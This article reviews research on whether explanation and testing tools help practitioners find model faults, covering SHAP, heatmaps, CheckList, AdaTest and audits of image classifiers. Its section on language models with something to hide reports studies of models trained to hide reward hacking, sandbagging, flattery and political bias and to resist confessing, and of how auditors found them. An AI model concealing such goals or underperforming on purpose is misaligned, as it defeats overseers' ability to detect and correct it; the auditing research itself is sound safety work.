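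Still others used the charts to confirm what they already believed. One participant who saw genuine charts praised the model for expecting widowed people to earn more, since they were likely to have inherited assets. Another, who saw scrambled charts, thought it made sense that being college-educated, married and white went with a high income. If someone can explain a scrambled chart just as convincingly, the explanation isn't evidence that the model is sound.

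Checking an explanation doesn't help if the check relies on the same faulty data as the model. One participant ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, concluded "All's good!" and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same corrupted ages as the model.

Some participants were skeptical of the tools. One complained that the GAM charts offered no interpretation. Another could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to go back over every earlier answer, and came to doubt that SHAP was an interpretability tool.

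### Does a ready-made explanation make people less careful?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the comparison the earlier study lacked. They suspected that the cause was bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time, information and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough. Someone ordering food, for instance, may pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu.

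Their example from machine learning is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. It predicts survival for a 37-year-old who paid $52.55 for a first-class ticket. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not change the prediction, because first-class travel offsets the effect of age. Yet a change seems plausible, since older passengers were less likely to survive. Cutting the fare to $10 would change the prediction.

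In the experiment, 119 participants worked with the census data and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had an ordinary programming setup. Two groups also had charts from a GAM or from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users change inputs and compare cases. The researchers hoped interaction would encourage people to think harder.

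| Group | Correct answers | Minutes taken | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People with tools were much faster but scored about 17 percentage points lower. The interactive tools did not improve accuracy, and users found them tiring. One complained that the Explanation Dashboard "required too many clicks for one small change".

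These scores are worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. One question showed a bar chart of the contributions to a single prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The contributions added up to a high income, but a tempting wrong answer was that the income must be low because one of the bars was large and negative.

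Kaur and colleagues attribute the low scores to participants choosing plausible answers without checking them. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the low scores. Three of the five options were plausible by design, so random guessing would pick a plausible one 60% of the time. The four groups with tools picked a plausible option in 280 of 470 answers, also about 60%. Some participants may have settled for what looked right, and others may have barely tried.

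The comparison group also had some access to explanations. It had code for ranking the features and a link to software for explaining single predictions, and the hints contained some of the charts that the other groups saw from the start. Its members also read more documentation and wrote more code. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people receive immediately with ones they have to work for. It is good evidence that ready-made charts can discourage careful work, but it doesn't show that people would do better with no explanations.

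The two studies also found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who were confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). In the 2024 study, people who were confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (−0.25). This may be because the 2020 questions mostly asked people to read a chart, while the 2024 questions asked what followed from it. People may know whether they can read a chart without knowing whether they have drawn the right conclusion.

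### When two explanations disagree

Practitioners who doubt one explanation can try another method, and many do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where, according to one method, a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, and according to another, it weighed against refusal.

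Nearly all of them (24) considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose one explanation ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and savings highest. They share two of their top three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, so it is 0.

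The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two other methods, compared pixel by pixel, was 0.001. The amount of disagreement thus depends heavily on the data and the methods.

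Two explanation methods can rank features differently and both be correct, because they measure different things. For example, suppose the bank from earlier uses its score, 3a + 4b − 10, for an applicant with an income a of 1.5 units (€30,000) and savings b of 1 unit (€10,000). The gradient method measures how fast the score changes with each feature, which is 3 for income and 4 for savings, so savings come first. Another method multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 4.5 for income and 4 for savings, so income comes first. A user who does not know about this difference has no good basis for choosing between the methods.

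In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, five pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw disagreement, they could pick either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38% of the time.

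When a version of SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it in two thirds of disagreements. They chose the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with the explanations in front of them. Of the reasons they gave, 33% were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. Another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better.

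The most quoted result is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations arbitrarily or do not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model does.

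The study had no correct answer for which explanation to prefer, so it did not measure over-trust. It better supports the conclusion that people lacked a sound way to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would spare users the choice, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Why Shapley values invite misreading

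Even careful users can misread an explanation because of the mathematics behind it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values have properties people do not expect from an explanation.

One problem concerns redundant features, such as the education level that appeared twice in the census data. In the earlier example of a lender that awards 10 points only for a permanent job and a settled address together, each feature scored 5. Now suppose that the dataset contains a second, identical column for the address, and that knowing either copy reveals the other. There are six orders in which to count the three features. In four of them at least one copy of the address comes before the job, so the job completes the pair and gets the 10 points. Each copy of the address gets them in only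 one order. The averages are:

job: 4/6 × 10 = 6.67  
each copy of the address: 1/6 × 10 = 1.67

The lender treats every applicant as before, but the job now looks four times as important as either address column, and the two copies together reach only 3.33. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures, depending on whether the auditors counted a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

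Shortcuts that treat features as independent can also test the model on impossible cases. If a dataset records a loan's monthly payment, number of months and total to repay, the shortcut may combine one applicant's payment and term with another applicant's total, creating a loan that cannot exist. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its output may be meaningless, but that output still affects the score. Kumar and colleagues cite other researchers who exploited this with a model that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the impossible cases, so SHAP made it look fair.

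A Shapley value is also poor advice about what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Suppose a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of (x − 1)² is then 2, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the Shapley value of x is 2 − 0 = 2. Because x is above average and its Shapley value is positive, this person might try to raise x further. But the output is already at its maximum, and at x = 2 it would fall to 1. The Shapley value compares the person's output with the average and doesn't show how the output would change if x changed.

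Explanation scores can also hide differences between features that act together. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score, whatever its value. For example, if the features are 10, 1 and 2, the output is 20 and each feature gets a score of 6.67.

The calculation itself can still be correct. Shapley values divide a model's output among its features according to stated rules, and for a linear model with independent features, the result matches what most people mean by importance. Users go wrong when they treat the score as the answer to another question, such as whether a feature's data contain an error or whether the model would be more accurate without that feature.

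Kumar and colleagues link these problems to confirmation bias, citing fieldwork on a corporate data science team that Passi and Jackson published in 2018. When the team presented a model, project managers called it useful because some of its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuitions. A data scientist defended the surprising features by saying that models use complex mathematics to reveal things people may not know. By this reasoning, any feature, expected or surprising, would count in the model's favour. The evidence comes from only one team, but it was gathered at work rather than in an experiment.

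### How users choose and check their methods

In a 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, users of explanation methods described their own practice. The results below cover the 34 of 43 respondents who had used methods that explain a model after training. Of these 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the group leans heavily towards research. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

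| Question | Answer | Share of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| | Easy for the end user | 23.5% |
| How did you check correctness? | Compared with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| | A quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| | A user study | 11.8% |
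| | No check, but it matched expectations | 14.7% |
| | No check, and unsure | 8.8% |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check quality | 44.1% |
| | Computing resources or data | 29.4% |
| | Choosing the method's settings | 26.5% |
| | Choosing a method | 23.5% |
| How much did it help? | Significantly | 44.1% |
| | Moderately | 32.4% |
| | Slightly | 14.7% |
| | Not at all | 2.9% |

Altogether, 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Five people, like Kaur's participants in 2020, assumed that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The most common check, comparing an explanation with expert knowledge, has a similar weakness, since an expert can reject a faithful explanation of a faulty model and accept an unfaithful one.

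The survey shows that many respondents had no good way to find out whether they were mistaken. It can't show how many were, because it didn't test anyone's explanations. It is also weak evidence about engineers in companies, since few respondents worked in industry. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company, found that people with varied tasks faced nearly identical challenges with interpretability, which is some evidence that the difficulties are common in companies too.

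Moshkovitz and colleagues blame researchers more than users, arguing that the field has produced methods before deciding what an explanation is for or how to tell whether it is right. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined their goal. In a spot check of 25 of the model's answers, 88% matched theirs.

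They want papers to state who an explanation is for, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test whether the explanation helps people do a real task better. They also want designers to specify what a user can change in response to an explanation, since a developer may be able to retrain the model but a doctor cannot.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison with deep learning, which also advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. They argue that deep learning researchers could see whether predictions were improving, whereas explanation has no comparable measure of progress. Their argument is convincing where users are concerned. When 44.1% of a group made up largely of researchers do not know how to check an explanation, it is unreasonable to expect a busy engineer to work it out alone.

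### Can informal use still help?

A user may not need a perfect explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that practitioners may benefit from using explanations informally, but consider the benefits unreliable. Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values provide an answer themselves, but allow that they might inform an investigation that leads to one.

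The 76.5% of respondents who found explanations moderately or significantly helpful provide only modest support for this view. There may be bias in who responded, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand. Kaur's participants in 2020 were confident too. A reported benefit would be more persuasive if respondents had described a fault they found by using an explanation and then confirmed by other means.

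The experiments are also consistent with these tools being useful informally. Four of the eleven data scientists became suspicious about the ages, and some survey participants used the charts to argue against deployment. Naqvi et al. (2026) describe the tools' record in practice as mixed, which fits both results. None of the studies followed people working on their own models for months, when colleagues could question them and customers could complain, so they do not establish how often over-trust leads to a bad release.

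Informal use probably helps when the user checks the data after looking at the chart. Someone who sees the spike at 38 and opens the records can find the fault, far too many high earners of exactly that age, without needing to know what a SHAP score is. If they instead think of a reason why 38-year-olds might be well paid, they learn nothing about the model and may trust it more.

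## Do these tools help people find faults when tested?

Some tools do help, but many explanation tools help mainly when the user already suspects the fault. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers planted a fault, or used a real product, and tested whether people could find what was wrong. These experiments also help interpret low use. Practitioners may ignore a tool because they have never heard of it or because it doesn't work, and the tool itself needs to change only if it doesn't work.

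### Planted bugs and heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted bugs in the training data, model and test inputs of image classifiers, and compared the heatmaps from several attribution methods.

| Bug | What the researchers did | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance fell on the background |
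| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | Much the same map as with the correct label |
| Damaged model | Reset the weights layer by layer, starting from the top | With some methods, the maps barely changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave models pictures unlike those they had trained on | Maps often resembled those from a suitable model |

The researchers compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. In the background experiment, they first confirmed that the model had the bug by showing it empty skies and bamboo forests, 97% of which it classified as if the usual animal were there. They then compared each heatmap with a reference map that put all the importance on the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Against a more lenient reference, all 15 scored at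 least 0.78.

For the wrong labels, they trained the model once with a picture's correct label and once with the wrong one. The two heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer looking for bad labels would have seen little that was unusual.

In the human study, 54 people played quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for the sound model, depending on the type of heatmap, and 1 or 2 for the model with wrong labels. But people overwhelmingly based the low ratings on the predictions, which someone who recognises the breed can check without a heatmap. They also based their ratings on the predictions for the damaged model and the unfamiliar breeds.

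People were least sure about the misleading backgrounds, although the heatmaps showed this bug most clearly. Most people noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet the median rating was 2 or 3 and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on heatmaps in a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

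### When nobody has mentioned the fault

The researchers in that study knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who doesn't, such as one given a model without knowing that it detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. To check that a model relied on the added signal, they took pictures that it had assigned to other classes and added the signal:

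spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the signal's class

If a tag moves 90 out of 100 hand X-rays into the "pre-puberty" class, the score is 0.9. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as faulty and those below 0.1 as normal. This is the same check as pasting the horse tag onto the Ferrari.

The researchers tested three types of explanation: heatmaps, rankings of influential training examples, and concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "has a hospital tag".

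When a picture contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmap usually highlighted it. But heatmaps from normal models also tended to highlight the tag, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a model is faulty. All the heatmap methods did poorly with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On pictures without tags, three of the four heatmap methods still gave fairly different maps for the normal and faulty models, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer at work has only one of the two models, so they can't make this comparison.

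The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog classifiers for deployment. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The median ratings out of 5 were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
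| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations had some effect. Among people who got no warning, those who saw an explanation gave the faulty model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. A 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, and people who saw influential training examples also gave the normal model a 3. Only the group that had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Concept activation requires someone to define the tag as a concept before the test begins, so much of the work of finding the fault is already done.

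*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation at this task. This usefully challenges the earlier result about the methods themselves, but users can still overlook a clue in an explanation, as happened with the misleading backgrounds. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) adds that results from tests like these might not transfer to real-world debugging.

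### Letting practitioners explore

People in these two studies received fixed explanations and made a judgment. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) instead let practitioners investigate for themselves. They built an interactive interface using interviews and design sessions with 18 practitioners, then ran 18 one-hour sessions in which practitioners used it.

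Each participant took over a model that a departed intern had supposedly trained to recognise ten species of bird, and had to decide whether it was ready to deploy. The researchers had chosen the training pictures to create bugs. Every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, so the model relied on cacti to identify the species. The pine grosbeaks pictured were all red males, and the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches.

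The interface combined several types of explanation, and participants used them for different steps:

| Step | What helped |
|---|---|
| Deciding where to look | A table of the species that the model confused |
| Forming a hypothesis about a frequent failure | Ranked lists of features, such as "cactus", that the model used |
| Forming a hypothesis about a rare failure | Individual pictures and their heatmaps |
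| Judging whether a feature made sense | Notes on how an expert recognises each species |
| Checking the hypothesis | More heatmaps, the feature lists, or a search for pictures with that feature |

In earlier interviews, where practitioners had few or no explanations, most had skipped the last step. With the interface, participants found an average of 3.5 bugs and a suitable correction for each, and the best participant found seven bugs. Their corrections were specific. Five suggested changing the classes, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks.

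These figures somewhat overstate how well the interface works. After participants had explored freely, the researchers discussed four particular failures with them, so participants did not find every bug unprompted. The published charts leave out three experienced participants who did not want to search for bugs by looking at features and who found fewer than two bugs each. The study also had no comparison group working without the interface. Using the interface on a new model could be expensive, because the feature lists depend on paid workers who describe what the heatmaps highlight.

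Participants had the most trouble with correct predictions made for bad reasons. If the model recognises a woodpecker by the cactus in the picture, a table of errors still shows the prediction as correct. Participants did not think of such failures unless the researchers prompted them, though some came across one while investigating something else. One participant concluded from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for anything else.

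### Tests that suggest what to suspect

Guided testing tools help a person think of inputs that the model might get wrong. *CheckList*, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced for language models, is a grid. Its rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality:** simple sentences with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as negative.
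- **Invariance:** a change that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another.
- **Direction:** a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make it more positive.

Templates turn one idea into many tests. The pattern "I [didn't] [love] the [food]" gives 60 sentences when filled with three negations, four verbs and five nouns. In November 2019, commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

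Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft, then spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's model. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of customer complaints to learn from. It thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20 of them with the researchers' help. The team discovered many failures it had not known about, planned to fix them in the next version, and said it would definitely make CheckList part of its development. The researchers do not report whether it did.

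They also ran a controlled comparison in which 18 people had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Only one of them had worked on this task before.

| Help given | Tests written | Failures rated worth fixing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the failures themselves, but a newcomer who rated them again gave nearly identical results overall. Each group had only six people, so the small difference between the last two rows may be chance. The larger gain came from the list of abilities, just a page of things that might be wrong. Without it, people tested little besides typos, vocabulary and synonyms.

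### One round of testing, step by step

A list still leaves the user to invent the examples. *AdaTest*, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe, passes that work to a language model. A round of testing for a sentiment model goes like this:

1. The user opens a topic, such as neutral statements about sensitive subjects, with a few tests that the sentiment model already passes.
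2. A language model, GPT-3 in the study, reads about seven of the tests and writes dozens of similar ones.
3. The tool runs the sentiment model on all of them and puts the likeliest failures at the top.
4. The user reviews the top few. "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's model rated negative, is a genuine failure and goes into the collection. "I am tired of being silenced" does not, because negative is a reasonable answer.
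5. The user sorts the accepted tests into narrower topics, such as immigration, and starts again. The worst failures now serve as examples for the language model.

Repeating the process moves the tests towards the model's weak points. One user started with "This is not good", which the model rated as certainly not positive. Later rounds suggested "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which the model gave a 28% chance of being positive, and eventually "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it gave a 94% chance.

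To fix the failures, a developer trains the model further on the collected tests, then repeats the rounds because a fix often goes too far. After one model learned that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, it also labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. The error was found and corrected in another round.

In one experiment, ten people experienced in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The researchers also asked 24 people with no technical background to find harmless political comments that a moderation model labelled toxic. With AdaTest, these participants found about ten times as many as with a simpler tool in which they typed their own examples. They always used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain, though the researchers estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

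People wrote some of those comments from the point of view of the opposite political side. Other raters confirmed only half as many of these as of the comments people wrote from their own point of view. A tester who can't tell which sentences are valid will collect false failures, no matter how many sentences the tool suggests.

### Trials with company teams

Two product teams used AdaTest on their own models. One team maintained a system that matches text to videos, and outside reviewers had already red-teamed it several times. In one short session with AdaTest, the team found new problems, including gender bias, and passed them to its existing process for fixing such faults.

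The other team was building a model to recognise tasks, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow", in emails and meeting notes. It had already searched for failures with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples. After a five-minute demonstration, two members tested for an hour and found many failures they had not known about, including some they thought they had fixed. For example, changing the person doing the task from "Karen" to "I" changed the model's answer.

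One of them then spent about three hours fixing failures. Afterwards the researchers collected and labelled two new sets of sentences and compared the versions by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms:

| Version of the model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's own GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest examples | 77.3 | 76.5 |

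This is the strongest result for any tool discussed here, because practitioners found unknown failures in their own model and fixed them, and the researchers then measured the improvement on fresh data. However, the result comes from one team working for a few hours. The team fixed the failures by training the model on better examples, so it did not need to identify the bug behind each one.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) extended the approach to a large language model. Participants used AdaTest++, an improved version of AdaTest, to test GPT-3 and Microsoft's sentiment model, and found failures across 26 topics.

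### The same idea for images

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, describes a tool called *AdaVision*. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion. The user marks where the vision model passes or fails, and the next search looks for pictures that resemble the failures. A language model suggests further descriptions to try.

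Forty people with training in machine learning tested strong models for 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that searched only by description. For example, Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, and a leading classifier labeled microwaves in images of kitchen counters that had none.

The researchers also compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that sorts a model's known errors into groups and writes a caption for each. If a caption describes a real weakness, the model should often fail on new pictures that match it. The failure rates on new pictures were:

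| Source of the groups | Stronger classifier | Older classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |

Gao and colleagues put AdaVision's advantage over Domino at two to three times, though against the stronger model it was more than three. They had left out Domino's captions that made no sense or missed the object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". On the other hand, they used the AdaVision groups with the most failures, and one of the researchers did the testing for two of the six object types. The comparison is a better guide to what a motivated person can achieve with the tool than to what an average user would.

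Training the stronger classifier further on 600 pictures from these groups raised its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on its standard benchmark. Using 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects instead raised accuracy on the new pictures to 82.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on finding the failures.

### Language models with something to hide

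Newer tests use chatbots that researchers have trained to misbehave and hide it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how people or programs score its answers, and to hide that aim. Four teams that had not been told the aim looked for it with auditing tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 test, auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed from their outputs alone.

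People can find a hidden fault in games like these, but the games are a poor way to compare tools because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on example conversations showing the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

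| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from a set opening | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs and collect the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could have used raw text, it never did.

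One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely discovered this with chat alone. But when the tool made the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession.

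Of the tools tested, those that examine a model's internal activity are the most similar to heatmaps, and their results were mixed. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into features people can read. With it, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, but two of the best tools in the table reached 15. In another case it pointed to features about programming competitions, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

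Extra evidence could even do harm. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and many pursued the reports' suggestions instead of exploring. Kaur's participants also did less work when they had ready-made charts. The agent results come from a small AI model rather than human auditors, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than ones that arise by accident.

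### Which tools need a suspicion to start from

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues advise users who want to confirm a spurious signal with a heatmap or a ranking of training examples to choose a picture that contains the suspected signal. Concept activation requires the user to define the signal in advance. On present evidence, these three tools help users confirm a signal they already suspect, and only when it is visible. The feature lists in the bird study are a partial exception, since some participants spotted "cactus" or "water" while browsing, but most began with an error they could already see.

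CheckList, AdaTest and AdaVision require less from their users, who need only a topic and the ability to recognise a wrong answer. The tool suggests possible failures to check. However, CheckList can't directly reveal labelling errors, and AdaVision may not suit medical or satellite images, which are scarce in its collection. All three tools find failures but not the bugs that cause them, so it probably makes sense to test first and then use an explanation to investigate any failures.

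Practitioners who try heatmaps on an unknown fault and give up may therefore be right about them. Ineffectiveness is a much less convincing reason for not using guided tests. However, the people who built the guided-test tools also ran the trials, and in Microsoft's case they sat with the team and helped write the tests.

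## How do teams look for failures before and after release?

Before release, most teams look for failures by studying the mistakes a model makes on its test data. They learn of many other failures only after release, from live data, customer complaints and sometimes the press. When practitioners describe their work, they rarely mention the specialised tools that researchers have built for finding failures.

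### A room classifier with faults built in

*Faulty or Ready?* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how teams look for failures before release. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners with experience at 17 companies and public organisations. All had worked in the field for at least three years. Seven had a lot of experience with image models, seven had some, and four had built only a few.

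Every practitioner received the same fictional assignment. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern, who has since left, trained a model to recognise bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, and the practitioner must decide whether it is ready to deploy and, if not, what to improve. Practitioners could see example pictures with the model's predictions. They knew the company could also supply the model's overall accuracy and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each type of room for each of the others.

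The researchers built several faults into the scenario:

| Fault | How it appeared |
|---|---|
| Training pictures unlike those in use | The intern collected polished photographs from the web, but users would photograph ordinary homes |
| Objects that give the room away | Every living room had a television and no other room did |
| Irrelevant objects | Cats appeared in all the pictures of certain rooms |
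| Lookalikes | Living rooms that the model took for bedrooms contained a sofa resembling a bed |

Most practitioners focused on the model's wrong answers. Only two, both highly experienced, mentioned natural perturbations, which are unintended changes in the input such as poor light. One of them noticed that the training pictures were always bright, whereas a phone picture taken on a cloudy day could be very dark. Six practitioners worried about unknown unknowns, which are inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. These are hard to catch in use because the output shows no sign of uncertainty.

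A few practitioners considered whether the model might work better for some homes than others. One said that the difference between a kitchen and a dining room depends on the person and the culture. Another dismissed unfairness as irrelevant to this model. Balayn and colleagues question that view because rooms look different in different parts of the world.

Of the 18 participants, 17 discussed whether the model relied on sensible features, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Several would deal with wrong answers first. A few would never investigate a correct answer, since a model that recognises living rooms by their televisions still labels them correctly. These few would test the model on pictures like those it will be used on, and would suspect its features only if it made more mistakes there. This is reasonable if such pictures exist, but here somebody would have to collect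 them from blind people's homes, which privacy rules or contracts can prevent.

Proactive debugging means looking for failures when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Of the practitioners with moderate or high experience, 75% discussed it only when the interviewers prompted them, even though the brief contained strong hints that the training pictures differed from the ones users would take. The least experienced practitioners were mostly unfamiliar with it.

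These counts may understate what the same people would catch at work, where they would have colleagues to consult and perhaps a trial with users. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the model was imaginary. The study is better evidence of what practitioners think of first, which still matters when a deadline is close.

### From the confusion matrix to retraining

Practitioners usually started with the confusion matrix and picked the rooms that the model mixed up most often. Two experienced practitioners preferred to start with the rarest mistakes. One said these are the most informative and are few enough to examine one by one.

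The next step depended on experience. The most experienced practitioners worked by elimination. They first tried other model designs and checked whether each type of room had enough pictures, then turned to image processing and training settings, and examined the content of the pictures last. One said he could guess without opening any pictures that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. Less experienced practitioners started with the data, which they understood better. Some of them wrongly assumed that better data would fix any failure.

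A practitioner might compare all the kitchen pictures that the model had labelled as dining rooms with those it got right, and look for a pattern. If the correct ones were all white, the practitioner might guess that the model was relying on colour. In ordinary software debugging, the programmer would test this guess before changing anything, but only three of the 18 practitioners described any way of testing a guess other than correcting the model and retraining it. One of them would mask everything in the picture that was not white and see whether the model's confidence in the label "kitchen" rose. If it did, the training data probably needed kitchens in other colours.

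Most practitioners went directly to a correction, retrained the model and checked whether the results improved. Their corrections were varied:

- adding rotated or recoloured copies of the training pictures
- collecting more pictures of unusual beds, or masking the cats
- penalising mistakes on the most confused rooms more heavily during training
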